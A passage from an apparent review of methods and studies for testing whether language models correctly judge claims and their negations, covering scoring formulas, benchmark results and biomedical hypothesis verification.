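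The word "not" appears in one true and one false sentence, and so does the name of each hormone, so a model can't find the answer from any of these words alone. The tester should report accuracy for each of the four cells. Accuracy by polarity alone would not reveal the "not" rejecter, which gets 50% of both affirmative and negated sentences right. By cell, it scores 100% on true originals and their negations, and 0% on false originals and their negations.

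Models have learned to rely on "not". In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied FEVER, a general-knowledge fact-checking dataset whose writers had made many false claims by altering true ones. In the training data, 83% of claims containing "did not" were labeled "refuted". BERT, an early language model, reached 61.7% accuracy when given only the claims, without evidence. Always giving the same answer would have scored 33.3%.

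Schuster and colleagues then built a set in which every claim appears once with a text that supports it and once with a text that refutes it. For example, "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" appears with a real text about his 13 seasons there and with an invented one in which he played only for the Giants. NSMN, a leading fact-checking system, was 81.8% accurate on the original data and 58.7% accurate on the new pairs, where chance is 50%.

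The word "not" can also be a cue for the right answer. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined a test in which a model picks which of two assumptions makes an argument work. When only one assumption contained "not", it was the right one 61% of the time. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people, but BERT could reach 71% from the two assumptions alone. When Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the conclusion negated and the right answer swapped, BERT's best score fell to 53%.

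These models had trained on data that contained the cue. A current model that answers without such training hasn't learned a particular dataset's quirks, but it could pick up a similar pattern from worked examples in the prompt. Including both true and false statements among the affirmative claims and among the negated ones protects against this, whether the model links negation with falsehood or with truth.

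### Scores for probabilities

If the model gives probabilities, the tester can measure how well they fit together and how far apart they are. Writing p(H) for the probability of the original and p(not H) for that of the negation:

complementarity error = |p(H) + p(not H) − 1|

separation = p(H) − p(not H)

A model that gives a claim 0.9 and its negation 0.6 has a complementarity error of 0.5 and a separation of 0.3. If it accepts everything above 0.5, it accepts both. With that threshold, a model accepts one and rejects the other exactly when the absolute separation is larger than the complementarity error.

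A model that answers 0.5 to everything has a complementarity error of zero, but its separation is also zero and its answers contain no information about any claim. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier to read truth from a model's internal state, using complementarity instead of labels. To discourage the classifier from answering 0.5 to both members of a pair, they added a penalty equal to the square of the smaller probability. This penalty is 0.25 for two answers of 0.5 and zero only if the classifier gives one member a probability of zero. Their single estimate for the claim was the average of p(H) and 1 − p(not H), which equals ½ × (1 + separation). For the answers 0.9 and 0.6, this gives 0.65.

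The wording of a prompt can also reduce the error without adding any knowledge. The prompt in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) tells models to "err on the side of caution and output moderate probabilities" if they are unsure, which pushes both answers towards 0.5.

Separation should be positive when the original is true and negative when it is false, so the tester should reverse its sign for false originals before averaging. Otherwise, a "not" rejecter that gives 0.95 to every affirmative sentence and 0.05 to every negated one would have an average separation of 0.9, with zero complementarity error. Reversing the signs lowers that average to zero on a crossed set. A larger separation isn't always better, because a separation near zero may be right for a drug that nobody has tested.

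In *Beyond Calibration*, a study that includes biomedical research questions, Li, He and Li (2026) address several complications in averaging the complementarity error. They also report the error with its sign, which shows whether the model gives the two sentences too much probability together (a sum above one) or too little (a sum below one). Random variation between repeated answers inflates the absolute error even if the model is consistent on average, so they ask the same questions twice to measure that variation. Probabilities near 0 or 1 leave less room for small deviations, which can make confident models look more consistent than they are. To account for this, the researchers compare systems on pairs where both systems give the claim similar probabilities.

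The same error can also matter more for rare events. If a model gives a side effect a probability of 1% and its absence 94%, the sum is five points short of 100%, but the implied risk is either 1% or 6%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) accounts for this by dividing the error by √[p(H)(1 − p(H)) + p(not H)(1 − p(not H))], with a constant added inside the root. Without the constant, the side-effect answers score 0.19, and answers of 50% and 45% score 0.07.

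*Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) points out that the laws of probability alone don't force a model's two answers to add up to one, because separate requests give the model separate contexts. The answers do need to agree if a user wants to treat the number as the model's view of the claim, independent of its wording. How close real models come has to be measured directly, and Li and colleagues found that two ways of reading probabilities from the same model erred in opposite directions.

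### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

A model may also favour one answer whatever the claim. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, found a lean towards "no" regardless of what "no" implied. Signal detection theory, a framework widely used in psychology, separates this kind of lean from the ability to tell true sentences from false ones. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

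d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here the hit rate is the share of true sentences the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false sentences it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model distinguishes true sentences from false ones. The criterion, c, is positive if the model is biased toward rejecting sentences and negative if it is biased toward accepting them.

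A model that accepts 90% of true sentences and 50% of false ones has d′ = 1.28 and c = −0.64. A model that accepts 50% of true sentences and 10% of false ones has the same d′ but c = +0.64. Both classify 70% of sentences correctly. A model with the same d′ and no lean toward accepting or rejecting (c = 0) would accept 74% of true sentences and 26% of false ones. If errors on the two members of a pair are independent, removing the lean raises pair accuracy from 45% to 55%, even though the model is no better at telling true from false.

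It helps to calculate these scores separately for affirmative and negated sentences. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that a lean toward "yes" or "no" shifts the threshold for all items alike, so it can't by itself push sensitivity below chance. The topic matcher has a d′ of +2.56 on affirmative sentences but −2.56 on negated ones, where it accepts 90% of the false sentences and only 10% of the true ones. The "not" rejecter has no sensitivity on either kind of sentence, but it has an extreme lean toward "yes" on affirmative sentences and toward "no" on negated ones.

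A model that seems reluctant to accept claims may instead prefer the word "no". Dong and colleagues tested for this by asking whether using a certain tool is wise, along with reversed questions such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" favours the tool. A preference for "no" shifts the thresholds measured with the two wordings in opposite directions, so their average gives the model's real threshold and half their difference gives the preference. In four of the 16 open models tested, including three Qwen3.5 models, this preference accounted for most of the apparent reluctance. The other twelve were still reluctant after the correction.

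A tester could also ask both "Is this claim true?" and "Is this claim false?", but asking whether a negated claim is false creates a confusing double negation.

### Judging the members separately or side by side

Showing the model both members of a pair and asking which is true also avoids a lean towards "yes" or "no", but it is an easier task. If the model chooses the member to which it would give the higher probability, it is right whenever the separation has the right sign. To judge both members correctly one at a time, it also needs a separation larger than the complementarity error. A model that gives a true claim a probability of 0.9 and its negation 0.6 chooses correctly between them but accepts both when it sees them separately.

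Research on grammar has found large differences between asking models for judgments and comparing the probabilities they give to sentences. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which three versions of GPT-3 judged whether sentences were grammatical. Their accuracy was low, though above chance, and they leaned towards "yes". When other researchers compared the probabilities that language models gave to the same sentences in minimal pairs, the models were at or near ceiling on most of the grammatical phenomena. Critics objected that grammaticality is absolute, since a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, so a comparison measures something else. A similar objection applies to scientific claims, because people usually give a model one claim to check, without its negation.

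In side-by-side tests, models can also favor one option regardless of its content. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024), Mixtral chose option A for 70% of English items even though the right answer was equally likely to be A or B. The usual remedy is to run each item in both orders, as *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) did.

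*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) swaps the order too, and adds a control in which the model sees the sentences without the background needed to judge them. Accuracy should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, the model can infer the answer from the sentences alone. For drug claims, a tester could replace the drug's name with an invented one and check whether the model still prefers one claim in the pair.

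The biggest drawback of a side-by-side test is that it can't detect a model that would accept both claims or reject both if it judged them separately, because the model has to choose one. Random guessing also gets 50% of pairs right, instead of 25% when the claims are judged separately. The test still needs some pairs in which the original is true and some in which the negation is true, because a model that always picks the sentence without "not" gets every pair right if all the originals are true.

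A compromise is to ask about each sentence separately and compare the strength of the answers. *Prompts and probabilities* counts a pair as correct if

log P("yes" | good) + log P("no" | bad) > log P("yes" | bad) + log P("no" | good)

where "good" and "bad" are, in a test of claims, the true and the false sentence. This means that the odds of "yes" against "no" are higher for the true sentence. A lean that multiplies the odds by the same amount for both sentences cancels out. The score shows whether the negation moves the model in the right direction, but the verdict on the negated sentence can still be wrong, as it often was in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

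### A real case: eight models that judge images

In *NEGT2IBENCH*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) report flip rates and complementarity errors for real models. Their benchmark tests whether image generators obey prompts such as "a non-wooden bench". To see whether other models could do the scoring, they had eight models answer questions about 600 generated images and compared the answers with majority votes of three human annotators. For each of roughly 520 negated statements, they asked the models a question in two forms, such as "Is the bench wooden?" and "Is the bench non-wooden?"

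The last column is calculated from their other figures with the formula for pair accuracy, assuming that all the figures cover the same statements.

| Model | Right, affirmative question | Right, negated question | Flip rate | Complementarity error | Pair accuracy (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VQAScore | 61.3% | 58.8% | 80.0% | 0.160 | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.4% | 72.1% | 77.5% | 0.225 | 65% |
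| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% | 64.9% | 62.1% | 0.364 | 52% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.9% | 0.361 | 46% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 76.7% | 59.9% | 51.1% | 0.381 | 44% |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.0% | 54.7% | 46.7% | 0.431 | 37% |
| mPLUG | 59.3% | 50.7% | 46.3% | 0.330 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.4% | 59.7% | 40.7% | 0.589 | 36% |

Choosing a model by consistency alone would favor VQAScore, which has the highest flip rate and the lowest complementarity error, over the more accurate Qwen3-VL-32B. VQAScore gets both questions right for about 50% of statements and both wrong for about 30%. Qwen3-VL-32B flips slightly less often but gets both right for about 65% and both wrong for about 12%.

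Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 72.4% of affirmative questions correctly, but its flip rate is the lowest of the eight models. Elfatairy and colleagues conclude that it mostly repeats its answer to the affirmative question when given the negated one. Their accuracy breakdown also implies a strong bias toward "no", because the model must have answered "no" to both questions for about 57% of statements and "yes" to both for only about 2%.

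Some of these answers may be defensible. If a bench has a metal frame and a wooden seat, a person might also call it neither "wooden" nor "non-wooden". The human labels were uncertain too, since all three annotators agreed on only 70% of the negated statements, compared with 88% of the affirmative ones. Uncertain labels affect accuracy and pair accuracy but not the flip rate or the complementarity error. All eight judges are relatively small, with at most 38 billion parameters, and they judged pictures, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 handle biomedical claims.

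### What a perfect score leaves open

A model could get every pair right on a large crossed set by using memorised facts and a simple rule: if a sentence contains "not", remove the word, look up what remains and reverse the verdict. Its pair accuracy and flip rate would both be 100%, and its complementarity error could be zero.

One could argue that understanding "not" only means judging the original claim and reversing the verdict, because that is the correct way to judge a negated claim by the definition of negation. A doctor who knows that dexamethasone helps ventilated Covid-19 patients, and rejects the statement that it doesn't, is arguably doing the same thing.

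The simple rule responds to the word "not" rather than to what the sentence denies. "Insulin, not glucagon, lowers blood sugar" is true, but a model that removed the "not", recognised a familiar fact about insulin and reversed the verdict would reject it. The rule also doesn't help with "Glucagon fails to lower blood sugar", which contains no "not". A model that handles these sentences, double negations and unfamiliar wordings must have a rule that depends on what the sentence denies. It seems reasonable to call that understanding negation, even if the model learned it from examples.

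A model could reverse its verdicts correctly without understanding the hypothesis. It might not know that "X does not reduce mortality" allows for X increasing it, or which trial result would count against the claim. Memorised facts also don't help with a hypothesis that nobody had tested when the model was trained. Testing a model on new wordings shows whether it can apply the rule for "not". Testing it on new findings shows whether it can judge a claim it hasn't memorised, and a model could pass either test and fail the other.

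## Experiments on negation in general language

Researchers have tested negation much more on everyday facts, photo captions and logic problems than on biomedical claims. These tests show how models respond to "not" when the subject matter is easy, but few of them involve asking a model directly whether a claim is true.

### Tests from 2020 to 2023

The early tests used unfinished sentences. A model that completes "A robin is a" with "bird" should complete "A robin is not a" with something else. Ettinger (2020) tested BERT with such sentences and found it insensitive to the negation. Kassner and Schütze (2020) found that models were as likely to produce a false negation as a fact, as Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) recount in *Negation: A Pink Elephant in the Large Language Models' Room?*

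*Language models are not naysayers* (Truong et al., 2023) tested GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. The models often responded as if the negation weren't there. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. García-Ferrero et al. (2023) built a benchmark of about 400,000 sentences and found that models relied on superficial cues. Training on such sentences helped, but the models still didn't handle negation reliably.

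These models are obsolete, but the finding about size still matters. If it held generally, building larger models wouldn't fix the problem.

### True or false, given a text

Vrabcová and colleagues tested the finding with nine instruction-trained models from 2024. Each item has a short text, a sentence that the text supports or contradicts, and the negation of that sentence. The items come from FEVER, whose texts are facts from Wikipedia, and SNLI, whose texts are captions of everyday photos. A program negated the main verb of each sentence, and the researchers checked every English result by hand. For example, the program turned "There is no one running" into "There isn't no one running", which they changed to "There is someone running".

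The English set has 2,600 pairs from FEVER and 6,261 from SNLI. The text supports the sentence without a negation in 58% of the FEVER pairs and 52% of the SNLI pairs, so a model can't do well by rejecting every sentence that contains "not". The models had to answer "True" or "False" immediately. Their flip rates on the English pairs were:

| Model | FEVER | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, 3B | 73.5% | 81.2% |
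| Llama 3, 8B | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 64.8% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 89.5% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 92.7% | 80.9% |
| Mistral, 12B | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Mistral, 22B | 91.5% | 66.8% |
| Mistral, 123B | 91.3% | 80.6% |

Larger models clearly do better on FEVER. The rank correlation between size and flip rate is 0.82, where 1 means that a larger model always has a higher flip rate. On SNLI, the correlation is only 0.27. Vrabcová and colleagues suggest that this is because captions are less specific and rely more on common sense. Captions also leave much unstated, so a model that rejects both a sentence and its negation may sometimes be correct.

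The Qwen models did unusually well on English SNLI sentences without negation, but not on the negated sentences or in other languages. The researchers suspect that Qwen's training data included the original SNLI test. If so, memorised answers raised the models' scores on the sentences without negation and made them look worse at negation by comparison.

The team also translated the pairs into Czech, German and Ukrainian. The models did worst in Czech, but the paper contradicts itself on whether the differences between languages are statistically significant.

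The FEVER part is the test in this section closest to checking a scientific claim against an abstract. Its texts are much easier, but even the best model gave the same verdict to both sentences in about 5% of pairs.

### Telling the negation from near misses

A model can reverse its verdict on simple sentences without knowing exactly what the negation of a longer sentence is. So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-NUBench*, tested this by asking models to pick the correct negation from four options. For "He submitted the report and attended the meeting", the options would be something like these:

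- Negation: "He did not submit the report or did not attend the meeting."
- Local negation: "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting."
- Contradiction: "He withheld the report and skipped the meeting."
- Paraphrase: "He handed in the report and went to the meeting."

The second and third options are both opposite claims, because they and the original are all false if he attended the meeting without submitting the report. The second is harder to reject because it contains a "not".

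When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose between lettered options without any examples, it was wrong on 25.6% of the 1,261 items, compared with 75% for guessing. About three-quarters of its wrong choices were local negations. When So and colleagues instead scored the model by which of the four sentences it assigned the highest probability, it was wrong on 48.8%. Training on 3,772 sentences with their negations cut the second error rate to 24.4% but hardly changed the result with lettered options. The commercial models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, did best overall.

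The researchers wrote the negations and local negations by hand because language models, when asked for a full negation, often negated only part of the sentence. Test pairs built with a model may contain the same error. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model can judge facts, and a model that fails it could still judge "Insulin does not lower blood sugar" correctly. The benchmark is more relevant to conclusions that combine several findings, like the one from the cilostazol trial.

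### Repeating the original answer

The experiment by Yoon and colleagues uses questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" It requires knowledge of facts, because it counts only cases where the model answered the original question correctly. The full set of questions words the negation in four ways ("not", "n't", "never" and "by no means") and draws on six benchmarks, two of which ask about pictures.

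The open models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Within the Gemma 3 family, the rate fell with size, from 61% for the 4B model to 53% for 12B and 37% for 27B. Gemma 3-27B did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 5 and much better than GPT-5.6 Luna, both much newer models. The rates also depended on the questions. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer 34% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 45%. On SynthWorlds, which requires reasoning about invented people and places, the rates were 65% and 68%.

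"Madrid" is a wrong answer to the literal question. But hardly anyone would ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model that repeats "Madrid" may be treating the question as a mistake and answering the one the user probably meant. The researchers' checks deliberately ignored whether a question sounded natural. A true-or-false claim leaves less room for this kind of guess, because people deny claims all the time, and judging one doesn't require the model to come up with another answer. The repetition rates are therefore poor estimates of how often the same models would misjudge a negated claim.

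#### The proposed cause

Yoon and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models, mainly in Gemma 3-12B. Studies of people suggest that they use the original answer to work out what to exclude. The model seems to do something else:

1. Some of its attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, normally help to retrieve "Madrid" from "Spain". The negation weakens them.
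2. Other heads strengthen the information that the answer should be a city.
3. Certain neurons promote a favourite city, such as "Paris", largely regardless of which city the model has to avoid.

None of these steps checks whether the new answer differs from the old one. The process can therefore fail if the model gives "Madrid" such a high probability that the weakening isn't enough. It can also fail if the model's most probable answer is the one the question rules out, as "Paris" would be for "What is not the capital of France?"

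Measurements in Gemma 3-12B support the idea that the model registers the negation but responds to it too weakly. When the model successfully changed its answer, the negation reduced one head's attention to words like "Spain" from 36% to 9%. When the model repeated itself, that attention fell only from 38% to 17%. Doubling the effect of the negation on 256 selected neurons made the model change its answer in 41% of the cases where it had repeated itself.

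#### The training remedy

To strengthen the response, Yoon and colleagues designed a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It measures how the negation changes the model's logits and multiplies that change by a factor β of at least 1:

target logits = original logits + β × (negated logits − original logits)

The method uses the smallest β that puts another answer ahead of the original by a set margin. The margin is larger when the model was more confident in its original answer.

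Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 10 and "Paris" 6 for the original question, and the negation changes these to 8 and 7, so "Madrid" is still ahead. If the required margin is half of the original 4-point lead, "Paris" must lead by 2 points. With β = 2, the targets are 6 for "Madrid" and 8 for "Paris", which gives exactly that margin. The model then learns to match the targets, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

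The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B on negated PopQA questions. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on PopQA and from 47% to 85% on the other five benchmarks. The model's average score on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%.

The alternatives had worse side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers changed about as many answers as ALiT, but on average 92% of the new PopQA answers within a category were identical, so the model had in effect learned a stock reply for each kind of question. Two other methods changed nearly all the PopQA answers, but only about half of the new answers were the right kind of thing. A rise in the share of changed answers therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned what "not" means. ALiT has not been tested on true-or-false claims.

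### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

How a question expresses negation can matter more than which model answers it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026), by Hasan, Greff and Grissom, contains 14,320 questions about words like "probably" and "must". In one item, the model reads that Savir must be at the party and has to say whether it follows that he will probably be there. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and read the first word of the answer as "yes" or "no".

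The 29 models were asked "Is it incorrect that ...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that ...?", and then the same questions with "not correct" and "not valid" instead. They averaged 52.3% with the prefixes and 33.6% with "not". The table shows some of the individual results.

| Model | Accuracy, prefix | Accuracy, "not" | "Yes" answers, prefix | "Yes" answers, "not" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
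| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 18.1% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 69.5% | 44.6% | 23.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.1% | 35.9% | 82.7% | 88.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy of 17.5% on yes-or-no questions is far below chance, which suggests that it consistently gave the answer the benchmark counts as wrong rather than guessing at random. Most English speakers would probably do the same. Someone who asks "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" usually expects agreement, so "yes" means that it is correct. The benchmark scores "yes" as a claim that it is *not* correct. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, which makes the lower figures weak evidence of a failure to understand negation.

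Ambiguity may not explain everything. "Is it not probable that ...?" has the same structure, but the models averaged 56.5% on it, about the same as on "Is it incorrect that ...?" They averaged only 29.2% on "Does it not follow that ...?" Perhaps some of these phrases are more familiar as rhetorical questions than others.

A statement such as "Drug X does not reduce mortality" doesn't have this ambiguity, because it isn't a question. A tester can therefore put the negation in the claim and ask the same question, worded without negation, about both claims in the pair.

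### "Should" and "should not"

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested how 23 models respond to negated recommendations. They gave each model 14 ethical dilemmas, such as whether someone should steal to pay for medical care, and asked whether it agreed with a proposed decision. They worded each decision in four ways, including "should" and "should not", and each model judged each wording 30 times.

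The study's main score is the difference between the highest and lowest rates at which a model supports the action across the four forms, counting disagreement with "should not" as support. A score of 0 means the wording makes no difference, and 1 is the maximum. Small open models from US developers averaged 0.81. Among the models the study classes as commercial, the US group and the Chinese group each averaged 0.36, and individual scores ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

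For the two simplest forms, the results can also be expressed as rates of disagreement:

| Models | Disagree with "should" | Disagree with "should not" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese commercial | 69% | 27% |
| US commercial | 75% | 40% |
| Small open | 71% | 80% |

Elkins and Chun describe the small open models as effectively endorsing robbery when they disagree with "They should NOT rob the store". But the same models also disagreed with 71% of the "should" versions, which is hard to reconcile with endorsing the actions. They may have missed the "not" and rejected the action itself, or they may have favoured the word "disagree". Both explanations predict high rates of disagreement with both versions.

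Disagreeing with both versions can also be reasonable. "They should not do it" normally means that they ought to refrain, so it is the opposite of "They should do it" rather than its negation. Someone who thinks either choice is acceptable can reject both, and the researchers deliberately chose dilemmas without an obvious right answer. But rejecting both a factual claim and its exact negation is inconsistent, because one of them must be true.

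The gap between open and commercial models may be due to size, because the small open models had at most eight billion parameters. GLM-4.7, which the study counts as commercial although its weights are public, had the second-best score of all 23 models, at 0.13. Elkins and Chun argue that investment in alignment matters more than size, partly because size correlated only weakly with their score (−0.26, p = 0.36). But size could still have an effect even though the correlation was not significant, and small size and open release went together too closely in this sample to separate their effects.

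### Do models prefer "yes" or "no"?

People tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. If language models had picked up this tendency from human text, they would accept both a claim and its negation, even if they understood "not". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Daniel Braun tested five models for this tendency, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. The questions were about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. Braun asked each one in several ways, including a neutral choice ("valid" or "void"), a yes-or-no question ("Is this clause valid?") and a question about disagreement ("Do you disagree that this clause is valid?").

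The English results contradict the idea of a general preference for "yes". On 3,394 questions, GPT-4o chose the negative option, such as "void", 1,265 times in the neutral version. It answered "no" 2,145 times in the yes-or-no version, an increase of 70%. The increases for the other four models ranged from 31% to 203%. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement, because most of them also said "no" more often to the disagreement question. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so the right baseline is how often the model chose "valid" in the neutral version. GPT-4o chose "valid" 2,129 times there but answered "no" to the disagreement question only 1,476 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than their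 neutral choices implied.

A tendency to reject the statement therefore explains the counts better than a preference for the word "no" does. Alternatively, the models may have favoured the first option in the neutral version, which was always the positive one. In that case, switching to either of the other questions would reduce the number of positive verdicts.

The models also had no common lean towards "yes" or "no" on the probability benchmark. Hasan and colleagues measured each model's lean as its accuracy on questions where "yes" is right minus its accuracy on questions where "no" is right. Of the 29 models, 15 leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no", ranging from +84 points for Qwen3 0.6B to −66 for Gemma 4 E2B. Among the stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had +10, Claude Opus 4.7 −25 and GPT-5.4-mini −34. Models with a strong lean also did badly on questions without negation, so their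 errors on negated questions may have little to do with negation.

A preference for "yes" can therefore explain why some models accept both a claim and its negation, but other models are more likely to reject both. Researchers have to measure the preference for "yes" or "no" for each model and each way of asking the question.

### Why the results differ

Several of these studies tested Llama models with about eight billion parameters, with very different results. One model flipped its verdict on 89% of FEVER pairs. Another repeated its original answer on 71% of the negated questions from Yoon and colleagues. In *Thunder-NUBench*, the instruction-trained version picked the wrong negation 26% or 49% of the time, depending on the scoring. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because these figures measure different things. Reversing a verdict about a text that contains the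 answer is easier than suppressing a familiar fact and finding a suitable alternative.

The disagreement about model size stems partly from the choice of models. Truong and colleagues tested mostly models without instruction training and found that such training helped. Vrabcová and colleagues tested nine models, all with instruction training, and suggest this may explain why their result differed. Within the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models did better in the more recent tests of facts.

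Whether larger models handle negation better also depends on the measure. In the probability benchmark, accuracy rose from 50% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 65% for the largest, but the gap between affirmative and negated questions widened from 11 to 41 points. The smallest Qwen3 model had almost no gap because it answered "yes" to nearly everything, so negating a question barely affected its accuracy. The gap can therefore widen as models improve. The ambiguous wording "Does it not follow that ...?" also contributes to the gap, and larger models hardly improved on it.

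Vrabcová et al. and Hasan et al. mostly measured immediate answers, without step-by-step reasoning, which may underestimate models that people normally use with reasoning turned on. Elkins and Chun compared versions of the same models with and without reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast's score improved from 0.48 to 0.23 with reasoning, but other models gained less, and in some scenarios reasoning made the answers less consistent. The two versions of a model may also differ in their training, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the improvement.

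Finally, a model may understand a negation but be unable to give its answer in the required format. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) asked two small models which words in a sentence a negation applies to. After ten examples, Qwen3-4B got 76% right when it copied out the words, 70% when it put brackets around them, 33% when it named only the last one, and 0% when it marked every word in the sentence with a 0 or a 1.

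## Judging biomedical claims without a supplied text

The most direct test would be to ask a model about a biomedical hypothesis and, in a separate request, about its exact negation, without supplying any text. No large published study appears to have done this with current models and scored the pairs. The available studies each cover part of this test, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025. Errors in such closed-book tests are harder to interpret than errors about a photo caption, because they can come from missing biomedical knowledge as well as from mishandling the negation.

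### Seventeen medical hypotheses

In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 17 hypotheses, such as "chronic peripheral venous insufficiency causes chronic non-pressure foot ulcers". The hypotheses came from an analysis of diagnosis codes for diabetic patients who kept returning to the emergency room. Four clinicians judged 11 of the hypotheses to be supported and 6 to be unsupported.

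The models were much better at accepting hypotheses than at rejecting them. Most accepted all 11 supported hypotheses but rejected only one to three of the six unsupported ones. A program that always answered "yes" would have got 11 out of 17. Llama-4-Maverick did best with 14, DeepSeek-V3 got 13, and Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro got 12 each.

The paper's figures for GPT-4o are inconsistent. The model looks like an exception, with 9 right answers and a reported recall of 54%, which means that it accepted only about half of the supported hypotheses. But the models had to name three articles for every hypothesis they accepted, and GPT-4o named 46, which corresponds to about 16 acceptances. To accept that many, it must have accepted at least 10 of the 11 supported hypotheses.

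Six unsupported hypotheses are too few to measure a rejection rate. One rejection out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%, and three out of six with 12% to 88% (95% confidence intervals). The study therefore can't show that Llama-4-Maverick is better at rejecting hypotheses than the other models. The imbalance between accepting and rejecting is harder to explain by chance. Gemini Pro made five errors, all on unsupported hypotheses. If those errors had fallen at random among the 17 hypotheses, all five would have been on unsupported ones about once in 1,000 times. But all eight models were tested on the same six unsupported hypotheses, and a different six might have produced different results.

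The prompt's wording probably encouraged acceptance. The model had to imagine being a medical researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis" and answer "Yes" or "No" to whether such evidence exists. A "yes" doesn't mean the hypothesis is true, because published papers also support some false hypotheses. A model could answer "yes" to both a contested hypothesis and its negation without contradicting itself, so the same prompt would not work in a paired test.

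The models also often accepted hypotheses without any real evidence. None of the 46 articles that Mistral named exist. Gemini Pro did best. Of the 48 articles it named, 28 exist, and 21 of those support the hypothesis in question.

None of the 17 hypotheses came with a negated version, but the results limit how well the models could have done in a paired test. A model that accepts a false hypothesis fails the pair, whatever it answers for the negation. If the six unsupported hypotheses are false, Gemini Pro could have got at most one of those six pairs right, and at most 12 of all 17. If some of the six are only unproven, their negations are unproven too, and a tester would have to leave those pairs out.

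### Do models reject too little?

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found a similar reluctance to reject in a much larger study. They had 26 models propose hypotheses based on puzzles from recent preprints, most of them in biology and medicine, and asked the preprints' authors to rate the proposals. They then gave the same task to Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and a version of o4-mini with web search.

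The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, whereas the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any dimension. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped. However, the ratings covered novelty and feasibility as well as the probability of being true, and the models agreed best with the scientists on probability. The scientists' ratings are also opinions about untested ideas, so nobody knows yet how many of the rejected ideas are false.

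The models in that study also rarely proposed that an expected effect is absent. The scientists proposed this in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed it much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did. This shows what models tend to write, but a model that almost never suggests "A has no effect on B" may still judge the statement correctly when someone else makes it.

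Newer models can also err in the opposite direction. In the biology benchmark from *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, exactly half of the hypotheses are supported, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the hypotheses probabilities that were too low on average. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, they would still assign the higher probability to the supported one about 75% and 74% of the time, respectively. The models saw between 1 and 16 results from related experiments, so this wasn't a closed-book test.

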